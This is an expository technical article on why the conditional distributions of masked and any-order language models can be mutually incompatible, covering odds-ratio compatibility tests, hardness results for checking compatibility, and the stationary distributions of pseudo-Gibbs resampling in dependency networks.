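# What counts as a model's behaviour when its conditional distributions disagree

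## Conditionals, joint distributions and policies

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of between ten thousand and a hundred thousand entries. As Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, developers train the main kinds of model to predict masked or future words in a huge amount of text, which gives them general language abilities.

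An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it, in one fixed order, so its predictions always combine into a single probability distribution over whole texts. A masked model predicts hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side, and its predictions can contradict one another. When they do, it is unclear what "the model's behaviour" or "the model's policy" refers to.

### Joint distributions and conditionals

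Two tokens, A and B, are enough to show the problem. Each is either "yes" or "no", so there are four complete texts. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every complete text of a given length, and the probabilities sum to one. For example, it might give 0.30 to "yes yes", 0.30 to "no no", and 0.20 each to "yes no" and "no yes".

A conditional is the set of probabilities for one missing token when certain other tokens are visible. The joint distribution determines every conditional. For example, A is "yes" in two texts, which have probabilities 0.30 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total gives the conditional for B when A is "yes", so B is "yes" with probability 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. In this table, the probability that A is "yes" when B is "yes" is also 0.6. With neither token visible, each is "yes" with probability 0.5.

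Language models go in the opposite direction, from conditionals to texts, because a table of every text's probability would be too large to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts 100 tokens long. A network therefore computes conditionals on demand, and whether any joint distribution is consistent with them depends on which conditionals it computes.

### Autoregressive models

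In training, an autoregressive network receives the start of a text from the training data and outputs a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Generation uses the same conditional distributions. A program feeds the network a prompt, draws a token from the probabilities it returns, appends that token to the text and repeats.

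The chain rule of probability connects these conditionals to whole texts. For a text with tokens x1 to xL it reads as follows, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(x1, x2, …, xL) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xL | x1, …, xL−1)

The chain rule is a fact about any joint distribution that already exists, but for an autoregressive model it defines the joint distribution as the product of whatever conditionals the network returns. These products are never negative, and they sum to one over all texts of length L. Summing over the last token with the first L−1 tokens fixed removes the final factor, because that factor sums to one. Repeating this for each earlier token, back to the first, leaves a total of one. The argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so it also holds for a network with random parameters.

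Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains that the joint distribution and the next-token conditionals determine each other. The penalties for the tokens in a text add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so fitting the next-token predictions and fitting the joint distribution are the same task. If texts can be of unlimited length, the model also needs an end-of-text token that it is certain to produce eventually. Otherwise, some of the probability goes to texts that never finish. Texts of a fixed length don't need this condition.

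Suppose an autoregressive model makes A "yes" half the time and makes B repeat A with probability 0.6. By the chain rule, these probabilities give the table above. It follows that, given B, A matches it with probability 0.6 too. The model doesn't specify this conditional separately, so no conflict can arise.

### Masked models

The best-known masked model is BERT. To train it, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the token positions in each passage at random and replaced most of the tokens there with a special mask symbol. The network had to recover the original tokens at all the chosen positions from the text on both sides. The penalty was again minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token. A masked model does not explicitly define a probability for a whole text, as Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) note in *Deriving Language Models from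 Masked Language Models*. This did little harm because BERT was used for tasks that don't need one, such as classifying sentences or finding an answer in a passage.

To generate text, the network must also handle any number of gaps, from one to the whole text. A masked model trained for this is an any-order model. *From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe, which is to draw a number n between zero and the length of the text, hide n positions chosen at random, and average the penalty over those positions. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained their model LLaDA almost the same way, drawing a hiding rate between zero and one and hiding each token independently at that rate. Both methods produce a network that takes a text with any pattern of gaps and returns, in a single pass, separate probabilities for each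 gap.

A program that generates text with such a network starts from a prompt followed only by gaps. It repeatedly picks some of the gaps and fills each with a token drawn from the network's probabilities for that gap. The unmasking rule determines which gaps it picks. The rule can go from left to right, choose at random, or choose the gaps where the most likely token has the highest probability. Diffusion language models such as LLaDA work like this, with various refinements.

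A masked model's conditionals need not agree with one another. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain why by counting free probabilities. A joint distribution over two yes/no tokens, A and B, has four probabilities that must sum to one, so three are free. An autoregressive model also supplies three: one for A, and one for B under each value of A. A masked model supplies six. Two apply when both tokens are hidden, two give A under each value of B, and two give B under each value of A.

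The surplus grows with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a joint distribution over L tokens has V^L − 1 free numbers. The full conditionals, which predict one token when all the others are visible, have L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), or close to L times as many. For a text of a thousand tokens, that is nearly a thousand times as many as the joint distribution has, and conditionals with two or more gaps add still more.

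Surplus conditionals can contradict each other, though the network could in principle learn consistent ones. Training penalises each prediction separately, and no term in the loss compares the conditional for A given B with the one for B given A. *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) points out that masked training has no mechanism to ensure a unique joint distribution. Computing a joint probability for two hidden tokens takes two passes, and the inputs to those passes depend on which token is predicted first. Ten hidden tokens can be predicted in more than 3.6 million orders, each with its own product of conditionals.

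Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that a perfectly trained network, one whose every conditional matches the data, gives the same result in either order, because all its conditionals come from the joint distribution that generated the data. Real networks fall short of this because they have limited capacity and training covers only a small part of the possible patterns of gaps. Kim sees nothing in the architecture that would make the conditionals agree exactly, and treats exact agreement as a special case.

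### One network, three distributions

Suppose someone queries a masked model about the two-token text, and it returns these conditionals:

- With both tokens hidden, each is "yes" with probability 0.5.
- With B visible, A equals B with probability 0.9.
- With A visible, B equals A with probability 0.6.

A program can fill A first and then B, or B first and then A. Writing q for the network's conditionals, the two orders give a text these probabilities:

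A, then B: q(A) × q(B | A)

B, then A: q(B) × q(A | B)

For "yes yes", the first is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The program can also fill both gaps from the same pass. Each token then comes from its own probabilities without regard to the other, and "yes yes" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The full results are:

| Text (A B) | A, then B | B, then A | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
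| yes yes | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| yes no | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| no yes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| no no | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| **A and B agree** | **60%** | **90%** | **50%** |

Every column is a proper joint distribution, but none has all the network's conditionals. In the first column, A matches a visible B 60% of the time, while the network gives 90%. In the second, B matches a visible A 90% of the time, while the network gives 60%. No joint distribution can have both of the network's conditionals, because they imply different rates of agreement between A and B. If A matches B with probability 0.9 whichever value B takes, the two agree 90% of the time overall, but the conditional for B given A implies 60%. A set of conditionals is compatible when a single joint distribution has them all, so the network's conditionals are incompatible.

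The 50% figure has a different cause, which perfect training would not remove. Suppose A and B agree in 90% of the data, and a network has learned every conditional exactly. Filling one token at a time, in either order, would now give 90% agreement, but filling both at once would still give 50%, because each token is drawn independently of the other. Similarly, if a two-word gap is equally likely to be "New Delhi" or "Buenos Aires", independent draws produce "New Aires" or "Buenos Delhi" half the time. Torroba Hennigen and Kim observe that a masked model does technically define a joint distribution over its gaps in this way, but only by assuming that the missing tokens are independent given the visible ones, which is false of language. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) treats this as a more fundamental limitation than the errors in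 the learned conditionals. People accept the limitation because filling several gaps per pass is faster.

### Where the policy is

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. A policy maps each state to probabilities of actions. For an autoregressive model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network's conditionals are the policy. Users often alter these conditionals, for instance by lowering the temperature setting, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The unaltered conditionals still define one distribution, which can serve as a reference for the altered ones.

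For a masked model, the state is a partly filled text, and an action is a choice of which gaps to fill and what to put in them. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) write the probability of each step as the probability that the unmasking rule picks those positions times the probability of the tokens placed there. The network supplies only the second factor, so a trained masked network is only part of a policy. Turok and colleagues conclude that it defines a family of distributions over text, one for each unmasking rule. These distributions are identical when the conditionals are compatible and the program fills one gap at a time. When the conditionals are incompatible, the rule affects how likely each text is.

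The unmasking rule also affects the structure of what full-size networks write. Kim and colleagues took several published any-order models that write computer code and varied only the unmasking rule, filling one token per step. They then compared the syntax trees of the resulting programs. Rules that fill the most confident gap first gave programs close in structure to those written from left to right, while a random order gave programs that were less close. The experiment does not isolate the effect of incompatibility, because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.2, and a low temperature can make orders diverge even when the original conditionals are compatible.

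In the two-token case the network is likewise the same in all three columns, but A and B agree 60%, 90% or 50% of the time depending on the rule for filling them in, so it is unclear which figure is the network's behaviour. If a specification requires A and B to agree at least 80% of the time, the network meets it only when the program fills B first. A tester who reports a pass has therefore tested the network together with a rule. Whoever trains the network to meet the requirement also has to choose a rule, because raising the 0.9 to 0.99 would not change how often A and B agree when the program fills A first.

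## Theorems on when conditionals fit one joint distribution

### Counting the conditions

Because of this surplus of free probabilities, a masked model's conditionals can be compatible only if some of them follow from the others. The full conditionals have L(V^L − V^(L−1)) free probabilities. This is the product of L positions for the missing token, V^(L−1) ways to fill the other positions, and V − 1 free probabilities per prediction, since each prediction's probabilities must sum to 1.

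For two tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the full conditionals have (V − 1)² more free parameters than the joint distribution. When all probabilities are positive, this difference is the number of independent equations the conditionals must satisfy to fit one joint distribution. For each setting of the surrounding text, that is one equation for two yes/no tokens and about 2.5 billion for two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

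Counting alone doesn't show that a trained network breaks any of these equations. Young and colleagues call the surplus a prerequisite for inconsistency and leave how inconsistency forms during training to later work. Testing whether a particular set of conditionals is compatible requires checking the equations themselves.

### The four-point condition

Take two possible values of A, written a and a′, and two possible values of B, written b and b′. They make four texts. If all the conditionals are positive, they are compatible exactly when the following equation holds for every such choice:

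[q(a | b) × q(a′ | b′)] / [q(a′ | b) × q(a | b′)] = [q(b | a) × q(b′ | a′)] / [q(b′ | a) × q(b | a′)]

Each side is an odds ratio, which measures how strongly two variables go together. The left side uses only predictions of A, and the right side uses only predictions of B. Slavkovic and Sullivant, in *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety*, describe the equality of odds ratios as a well-known compatibility test for positive tables. Young and colleagues trace it to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Barry Arnold and James Press.

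In the two-token example, A matches a visible B with probability 0.9, so the odds ratio from the predictions of A is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81. B matches a visible A with probability 0.6, so the odds ratio from the predictions of B is (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 2.25. The two ratios would be equal if both sets of conditionals came from one joint distribution, so no such distribution exists.

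It is easy to prove that compatible conditionals satisfy the equation. Suppose a joint distribution P has all of them. Then q(a | b) is P(a, b) / P(b), and q(a′ | b) is P(a′, b) / P(b). Dividing one by the other cancels P(b) and leaves P(a, b) / P(a′, b). The same happens with b′, so the whole left side becomes

[P(a, b) × P(a′, b′)] / [P(a′, b) × P(a, b′)]

On the right side, P(a) and P(a′) cancel in the same way and leave the same expression.

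For the converse, Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, constructs the joint distribution explicitly. Choose any reference text (a₀, b₀) and give every text the weight

w(a, b) = [q(b | a₀) / q(b₀ | a₀)] × [q(a | b) / q(a₀ | b)]

This amounts to starting at the reference text, changing B from b₀ to b, and then changing A from a₀ to a. Each change multiplies the weight by the probability of the new token divided by that of the old one. Dividing all the weights by their total gives a joint distribution. For a fixed b, the only factor that varies with a is q(a | b), so this distribution has the right conditionals for A. To check the conditionals for B, apply the four-point condition to a, a₀, b and b₀. It implies that changing A first and B second gives the same weight:

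w(a, b) = [q(a | b₀) / q(a₀ | b₀)] × [q(b | a) / q(b₀ | a)]

In this form, the only factor that varies with b is q(b | a), so the conditionals for B are right too.

The construction also shows how the example fails. We start at "yes yes" with weight 1. Changing B first gives "yes no" a weight of 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, and then changing A multiplies this by 0.9 / 0.1, which gives "no no" a weight of 6. Changing A first gives "no yes" a weight of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, and then changing B multiplies this by 0.6 / 0.4, which gives "no no" a weight of 1/6. The same network therefore makes "no no" six times as likely as "yes yes" by one route and a sixth as likely by the other. The two results differ by a factor of 36, which is 81 divided by 2.25.

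Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, give the 1989 theorem in a form that also covers zero probabilities. Two sets of conditionals are compatible if they have zeros in the same places and if, everywhere else, the ratio q(a | b) / q(b | a) is the product of a factor that depends only on a and a factor that depends only on b. This is because the ratio equals P(a) / P(b) in a joint distribution. The factor that depends only on a is therefore proportional to the marginal probabilities of A, at least when all conditionals are positive. In the example, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 when the tokens agree and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 when they differ. It cannot be factored this way, because the product of the ratios for the two agreeing texts would then have to equal the product for the two disagreeing texts, and these products are 2.25 and 0.0625.

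### Longer texts

With more than two tokens, the four-point condition must hold for every pair of positions, whatever tokens fill the others. A longer version of the same construction then gives the joint distribution. Julian Besag published this version in 1974, and Torroba Hennigen and Kim apply it to masked models. It starts from an arbitrary reference text, the pivot, and changes it into the target text one position at a time, from the last to the first. Each step multiplies the weight by the ratio of the new token's probability to the old token's, given the tokens currently in the other positions. Making the changes in a different order gives the same weight, because any two orders differ by a series of swaps between neighbouring steps, and the four-point condition guarantees that no swap alters the weight.

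If the conditionals are compatible, every pivot leads to the same joint distribution. As Yu notes in *Markov Random Fields*, Besag also proved that this is the only distribution with those full conditionals, provided that tokens that can occur separately can also occur together. If the conditionals are incompatible, the result depends on the pivot. In the example, applying the rule above from "yes yes" gives "no no" a probability of 77%, while starting from "no no" gives it 13%. Both distributions keep the network's conditionals for A, which matches B 90% of the time, but each keeps only half of the network's conditionals for B. With "yes yes" as the pivot, B still matches a "yes" in A with probability 0.6, but it matches a "no" with probability 54/55.

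If the network used this 54/55 probability in predicting B when A is "no" and kept its other full conditionals, both odds ratios would be 81 and the full conditionals would no longer conflict. But in the resulting joint distribution, A is "yes" with probability 3/14, while the network gives 0.5 when both tokens are hidden. An any-order model makes predictions with any number of tokens hidden, so all of those predictions have to fit the joint distribution, including the full conditionals.

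### The same probability in every order

There is a single test that covers all of an any-order model's conditionals. Let π be an order for filling the positions of a text x. Filling one position at a time gives the text the log-probability

log P_π(x) = log q(x_π(1)) + log q(x_π(2) | x_π(1)) + … + log q(x_π(L) | x_π(1), …, x_π(L−1))

The conditionals are compatible exactly when, for every text, this sum is the same for every order. Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, gives the argument for one direction. If all the conditionals come from a joint distribution P, each term is the log-probability of the tokens filled through that step minus the log-probability of those filled before it. Everything cancels except log P(x), which does not depend on the order.

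Conversely, if every order gives the same distribution P, then the network's conditionals are all P's conditionals. For any token i and any set S of visible tokens, we can use an order that fills S first, then i, then the rest. Summing over the tokens that come after i removes their factors, as it did for an autoregressive model, and leaves P's probability for S and i together. Dividing this by P's probability for S gives P's conditional for i given S. The only factor left after the division is the network's conditional for i given S, so the two are equal.

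All L! orders agree if, for any visible tokens S and any two hidden positions i and j, filling i and then j gives the same probability as filling j and then i. This check is enough because any order can become any other by swapping neighbouring steps. The two-token example fails this check for every text. "Yes yes" has probability 0.30 in one order and 0.45 in the other, and "yes no" has 0.20 and 0.05.

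Taguchi uses the identity to argue against treating the gap between a text's left-to-right and right-to-left scores as a fact about the text, such as whether its sentences form a causal sequence. A compatible model has a gap of zero for every text, so any gap is due to incompatibility in the model, although some texts may expose more of it than others. In the example, the gap changes sign between "yes yes" and "yes no".

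### Conditionals with zeros

Networks that use softmax give every token a positive probability, at least before rounding. Zeros appear when a sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the fifty most likely at each step. The four-point condition is then no longer enough to show that the altered conditionals fit one joint distribution, because it may reduce to 0 = 0 once both sides are written as products.

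Barry Arnold and Dattaprabhakar Gokhale published a counterexample in 1998, which Emerson reproduces. A and B each have three possible values, 1, 2 and 3, and only six of the nine texts have positive probability:

| Text (A B) | Probability of B given A | Probability of A given B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

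Any choice of two values for A and two for B includes at least one of the three impossible texts, so every four-point equation holds trivially. But the six possible texts form a ring in which each differs from the next by one token. Going down the table, changing B leaves the weight the same, because both options have probability 1/2. Changing A halves the weight, because the probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Three of the six steps change A, including the step from "3 1" back to "1 1". After a full circuit, "1 1" would have an eighth of its original weight, so no joint distribution fits these conditionals.

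The general rule therefore has two parts: the full conditionals must have their zeros in the same places, and the ratios around every loop of possible texts, whatever its length, must multiply to one. Slavkovic and Sullivant prove this for any number of variables. When the conditionals are positive, all longer loops break down into four-point loops, so only the four-point loops need checking.

Zeros can also allow more than one joint distribution to fit the same conditionals. Suppose A always copies a visible B, and B always copies a visible A. Then "yes yes" and "no no" can have any probabilities that sum to one without changing the full conditionals. Arnold and colleagues give a continuous example with two separate regions, where the conditionals don't determine how much probability belongs in each.

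With separate regions, it also matters how much of a network's conditionals a joint distribution has to match. A joint distribution doesn't define conditionals for contexts to which it gives zero probability, so it doesn't constrain predictions there. Emerson calls conditionals weakly compatible if some joint distribution agrees with them wherever its own conditionals are defined. They are strongly compatible if that distribution also gives positive probability to every text to which either conditional does.

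For example, suppose the tokens in the two-token example can also be "red" or "blue". When the visible token is a colour, the other matches it with probability 0.8, and colours never appear with "yes" or "no". The conditionals are then weakly but not strongly compatible, because a joint distribution can fit them only by giving all its probability to the colours and none to "yes" and "no", where the conditionals are inconsistent. The same can happen when the conditionals lead out of a region but never back into it, since a joint distribution must then give that region zero probability. Weak compatibility therefore gives little support for treating the joint distribution as a description of the network's behaviour, because the distribution may give zero probability to almost all the texts that people care about.

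### The difficulty of checking

Arnold and colleagues explain that, for small tables, a computer can check whether the conditionals fit one joint distribution by treating the probability of each text as an unknown and solving the resulting linear equations. This is impossible for a language model because there are too many possible texts, and each one adds an unknown. Emerson asks whether another method could work directly from the network, without listing its predictions.

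In Emerson's formal version, x and y are strings of yes/no values. One arithmetic circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, computes the probability of x given y, and another computes the probability of y given x. If they can also take the larger of two numbers, such circuits can simulate many common neural networks to any chosen precision. Emerson asks how the effort of deciding whether the two conditionals are compatible grows with the size of the circuits.

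Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete when all probabilities are positive. It is in co-NP because every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case four strings that break the four-point condition. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in co-NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

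To prove this, Emerson shows that a fast compatibility checker would also solve a problem called TAUTOLOGY, which is already known to be co-NP-complete. The input is a logical formula with n yes/no variables, and the question is whether it is true for all 2ⁿ ways of setting them. The proof turns the formula into a pair of conditionals:

- Given any y, all 2ⁿ values of x are equally likely.
- Given an x that makes the formula true, all 2ⁿ values of y are equally likely.
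- Given an x that makes the formula false, the value y = x is twice as likely as each of the others.

A formula with two variables has four possible strings of truth values. If x makes the formula true, each value of y has probability 1/4. If x makes it false, the value of y that matches x has probability 2/5 and each of the others has probability 1/5. If the formula is always true, both conditionals are uniform, so they are compatible. If it is false for some x*, take x* and any other string x₀ as the two values of both x and y. The predictions of x have an odds ratio of 1, while the predictions of y have an odds ratio of 2, or of 4 if the formula is also false for x₀, so the conditionals are incompatible. Deciding compatibility therefore decides whether the formula is a tautology.

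The same idea works for the single-token predictions of a masked model. Let n tokens hold the settings of the variables, and add two more tokens, A and B. Every full conditional is 50/50, except that B matches A with probability 0.6 when the settings make the formula false. The full conditionals are compatible only if the formula is always true. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and the conditionals might conflict in only one of them, so random testing would almost never find the conflict.

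When zeros are allowed, deciding either weak or strong compatibility is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. It contains all of co-NP, and researchers generally expect it to contain much harder problems too. The extra difficulty arises because a contradiction may appear only around a loop of exponentially many changes, so checking for it can require finding out whether two strings are connected at all. Polynomial memory is still enough, because a program following the loop has to store only the starting string, the current string and the product of the ratios so far. If that product has too many digits to store, the program can track one prime factor at a time.

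### Compatible conditionals without a compact joint distribution

Even when a joint distribution exists, it may be impossible to write down. Emerson gives an example in which x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Given x, y equals x with probability 2/3 and x + 1 with probability 1/3. Given y, x equals y − 1 with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3. At the ends of the range, where only one option is left, that option has probability 1.

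For n = 1, this is a pair of yes/no tokens, and the joint distribution gives the texts "0 0", "0 1" and "1 1" probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each text in the chain is half as likely as the one before. The chain has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 texts, so the last probability shrinks extremely fast as n grows. For n = 100, writing that probability exactly would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary digits, although a few lines of code can compute the conditionals.

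Under a standard assumption about complexity classes, Emerson shows that some compatible conditionals have a joint distribution that no compact circuit can compute, even though the ratios between its probabilities are all short enough to write down. The assumption is that Σ₂ᴾ, the class of questions of the form "is there a u such that every v passes this quick test?", is smaller than PSPACE, as most researchers believe. Deciding whether a compact circuit for the joint distribution exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, while deciding compatibility is PSPACE-complete even when the ratios are short. If short ratios always came with a compact circuit, the two problems would be the same, and the two classes would be equal.

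Both results depend on some conditional probabilities being zero. When all of them are positive, the construction from a reference text computes the relative weight of any text from a few predictions, and only the total of the weights is infeasible to compute. The total is unnecessary for a compatible any-order model, because multiplying its conditionals in one order gives the probability directly. The results therefore matter less for an untruncated network than the co-NP-completeness of checking whether its conditionals are compatible.

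### Emerson's trade-off

Emerson concludes that models of high-dimensional data face a trade-off between tractability, flexibility and coherence. A tractable model can compute its predictions in reasonable time, a flexible one can represent a wide range of relationships, and a coherent one has conditionals that fit a single joint distribution. Scientists who trust their model's structure, for instance because it follows from physical laws, may accept slow computation to keep flexibility and coherence. Others lose flexibility by restricting the model to special circuits that allow fast exact inference. Masked models are fast and flexible, so Emerson expects them to be incoherent at times.

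Many applications need predictions from observed data and never use the joint distribution. Some tractable conditionals have no tractable joint distribution, so requiring models to start from a joint distribution rules out some that predict well. Emerson takes this as a theoretical reason to develop models directly as sets of conditionals.

A proof that compatibility is hard to check does not show that any particular network is incompatible, and a designer can guarantee compatibility by construction. Autoregressive models do this and are still very flexible, but they can quickly compute only each token's distribution given the tokens to its left. To predict a missing token from the text on both sides, an autoregressive model has to score the text with each candidate token in the gap. With several gaps, the number of combinations to score grows exponentially with the number of gaps.

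### What a test can establish

A four-point test on two positions needs only four passes through the network, one for each value of each token, and one clear violation proves that the conditionals are incompatible. Rounding errors alone will usually prevent exact equality in a real network, so it is more useful to measure how large the violations are, as later tests on trained models did.

No comparable test can prove that a network is compatible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, fully testing one pair of positions in one context takes 100,000 passes, and a 100-token text has around 10⁴⁶⁰ possible contexts for each pair. A tester can instead draw contexts at random and estimate how often violations occur. If 3,000 independent tests find no violation above some threshold, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one test in a thousand would find one. This result applies only to the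 kind of contexts sampled, and gives little information about unusual prompts or contexts chosen to expose a contradiction. Testing is unnecessary for a network that is compatible by design.

### Why training does not guarantee compatibility

Torroba Hennigen and Kim show why good training could, in principle, make a network's conditionals compatible. For a given visible context, the average penalty in masked training is the unavoidable uncertainty in the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true conditional to the network's. This divergence measures how much the two differ and is zero only when they are the same. The total penalty is therefore lowest when the network has learned the true conditional in every context, and these true conditionals are compatible.

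The argument covers only contexts that occur in the data. In other contexts, the network's predictions don't affect the penalty, and they depend on how the network happens to generalise.

Real networks also stop short of the minimum, and until they reach it, a lower penalty does not guarantee better agreement between conditionals. Suppose A and B agree in 90% of the data, each value is equally common, and a half-trained network gives a match a probability of 0.6 in both directions. Its conditionals are wrong but compatible. If further training raises that probability to 0.9 when predicting A from B but leaves it at 0.6 when predicting B from A, the average penalty for predicting A falls by 0.23 (using natural logarithms). This gives the network in the running example, which predicts better than before but has incompatible conditionals.

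A network can also violate the four-point condition by a large amount when its average penalty is only slightly above the minimum. If there are two possible tokens and the network gives one of them probability 0.01 when the true probability is 0.001, the average penalty rises by less than 0.007. But the odds change by a factor of about ten, and the four-point condition is an equation between odds. Texts that mix two plausible phrases, such as "New Aires", often have probabilities this low, and every four-point comparison of "New Delhi" with "Buenos Aires" includes such mixtures.

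## Theorems on what repeated resampling converges to

Even when a network's conditionals are incompatible, a program can use them to produce a joint distribution. It starts from any complete text, hides one token, redraws it from the network's full conditional, and repeats this with other tokens. After enough rounds, the starting text no longer affects how likely each text is. The resulting stationary distribution is a natural candidate for the model's distribution over texts. Most of the theory comes from statistics, where researchers have combined separately learned predictors in this way since the 1990s.

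### Dependency networks

Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization*, modelled data with many variables, such as which television programmes each person in a sample had watched. Learning one joint distribution and deriving the conditionals from it was slow when many variables depended on one another, so they trained a separate predictor for each variable, with all the other variables as possible inputs. They used decision trees, but any method that outputs probabilities would work. They called the resulting set of full conditionals a dependency network. Hofmann and Tresp, in *Nonlinear Markov Networks for Continuous Variables*, independently had the same idea and used neural networks as the predictors.

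Training each conditional distribution separately makes conflicts between them likely. With two variables, for instance, the predictor of A may discard B while the predictor of B keeps A as an input. A would then help to predict B, but B would not help to predict A, which is impossible in a joint distribution. In *Towards consistency in general dependency networks*, Gámez, Mateo and Puerta call this inconsistency the main drawback of the method.

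The conflicts do no harm for some uses. A television recommender needs only the probability that a person would watch each programme, given everything else that person watches, and each of these probabilities comes from a single conditional. A companion paper, *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (2000), tested such recommendations on records of television viewing and website visits. Dependency networks were almost as accurate as Bayesian networks, which multiply conditionals in a fixed order as autoregressive models do.

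Other questions need a joint distribution, for example how likely someone is to watch two particular programmes. To get one, Heckerman and colleagues used a procedure that they named pseudo-Gibbs sampling:

1. Give every variable an arbitrary value.
2. Go through the variables in a fixed order, redrawing each from its full conditional given the current values of the others.
3. Repeat this sweep many times and record the values at the end of each sweep.

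Gibbs sampling is the same procedure with compatible conditionals. The prefix "pseudo" marks the incompatible case.

### Existence of a stationary distribution

Heckerman and colleagues prove that if each variable has finitely many values and every conditional probability is positive, the procedure has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting point. The proof does not assume that the conditionals are compatible. The outcome of a sweep depends only on the values at its start, so the sweeps form a Markov chain. Because every conditional probability is positive, a single sweep can turn any set of values into any other. Every finite Markov chain with this property has a unique stationary distribution and converges to it.

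The other theorem covers compatible conditionals. If they all come from a positive joint distribution P, then P is the stationary distribution. The proof shows that a single redraw leaves P unchanged. Redrawing token i keeps the distribution of the other tokens, P(rest), and multiplies it by P(x_i | rest), which gives P(x) again.

A network with a softmax output satisfies the positivity condition. Any masked model therefore has a stationary distribution over texts of a given length, for any fixed order of visiting the positions. Researchers later generated text from BERT by this kind of resampling. The procedure uses only the full conditionals, so in an any-order model it ignores every prediction made with two or more tokens hidden.

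### The effect of the visiting order

In the running example, A matches a visible B with probability 0.9, and B matches a visible A with probability 0.6. If a program redraws A and B alternately, the tokens agree 90% of the time just after it redraws A and 60% of the time just after it redraws B. If it instead chooses at random which token to redraw at each step, it redraws each token half the time, so the tokens agree 75% of the time.

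| Text (A B) | Alternating, just after redrawing A | Alternating, just after redrawing B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| yes no | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| no yes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| no no | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| **A and B agree** | **90%** | **60%** | **75%** |

The alternating columns equal the distributions the program got earlier by filling two gaps one after the other. They match because the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 when both tokens are hidden, which is also the long-run frequency of "yes" under resampling. If that probability were 0.8 instead, the distributions from filling gaps would change, but the resampling distributions would not.

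With two tokens, the random-order distribution is always the exact average of the two alternating ones. Redrawing one token doesn't change the distribution of the other, so both alternating distributions give each single token the same probabilities, and so does their average. The result of redrawing A depends only on the distribution of B, so redrawing A from the average gives the 90% distribution. Likewise, redrawing B gives the 60% one. Choosing between these redraws at random therefore gives the average back. With three tokens, the result of redrawing A depends on the joint distribution of B and C, which can change during a sweep, so the random-order distribution need not be the average of the others.

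Heckerman and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the table. They call it "rather disturbing" that the stationary distribution is likely to conflict with many of the conditionals that produced it. In the random-order column, A and B match 75% of the time, although the network gives 0.9 for one direction and 0.6 for the other. They also find it disturbing that the result depends on the visiting order. In their example, B depends on A but A does not depend on B. Drawing A and then B makes the two dependent, while drawing B and then A makes them independent.

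### The "almost consistent" defence

Heckerman and colleagues nevertheless expected the conflicts to be small in practice. They assume that all the predictors learn from the same data, drawn from one joint distribution. With a large sample and sufficiently flexible predictors, every learned conditional should be close to the true one. The network is then "almost" consistent, and they conclude that different visiting orders will give similar joint distributions. If a large data set produced a network in which B depends on A but A does not depend on B, A and B would have to be almost independent.

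This argument assumes that small errors in the conditionals cause only small errors in the stationary distribution. The companion paper reports that Reimar Hofmann argued in 2000 that this holds for positive conditionals on discrete variables when errors are measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. It also reports that on several real data sets, dependency networks and Bayesian networks learned from the same data defined similar joint distributions.

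Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, object that a small change in a chain's transition probabilities can greatly change its stationary distribution. This is consistent with a result like Hofmann's, because how small an error must be to keep the stationary distribution close depends on the conditionals.

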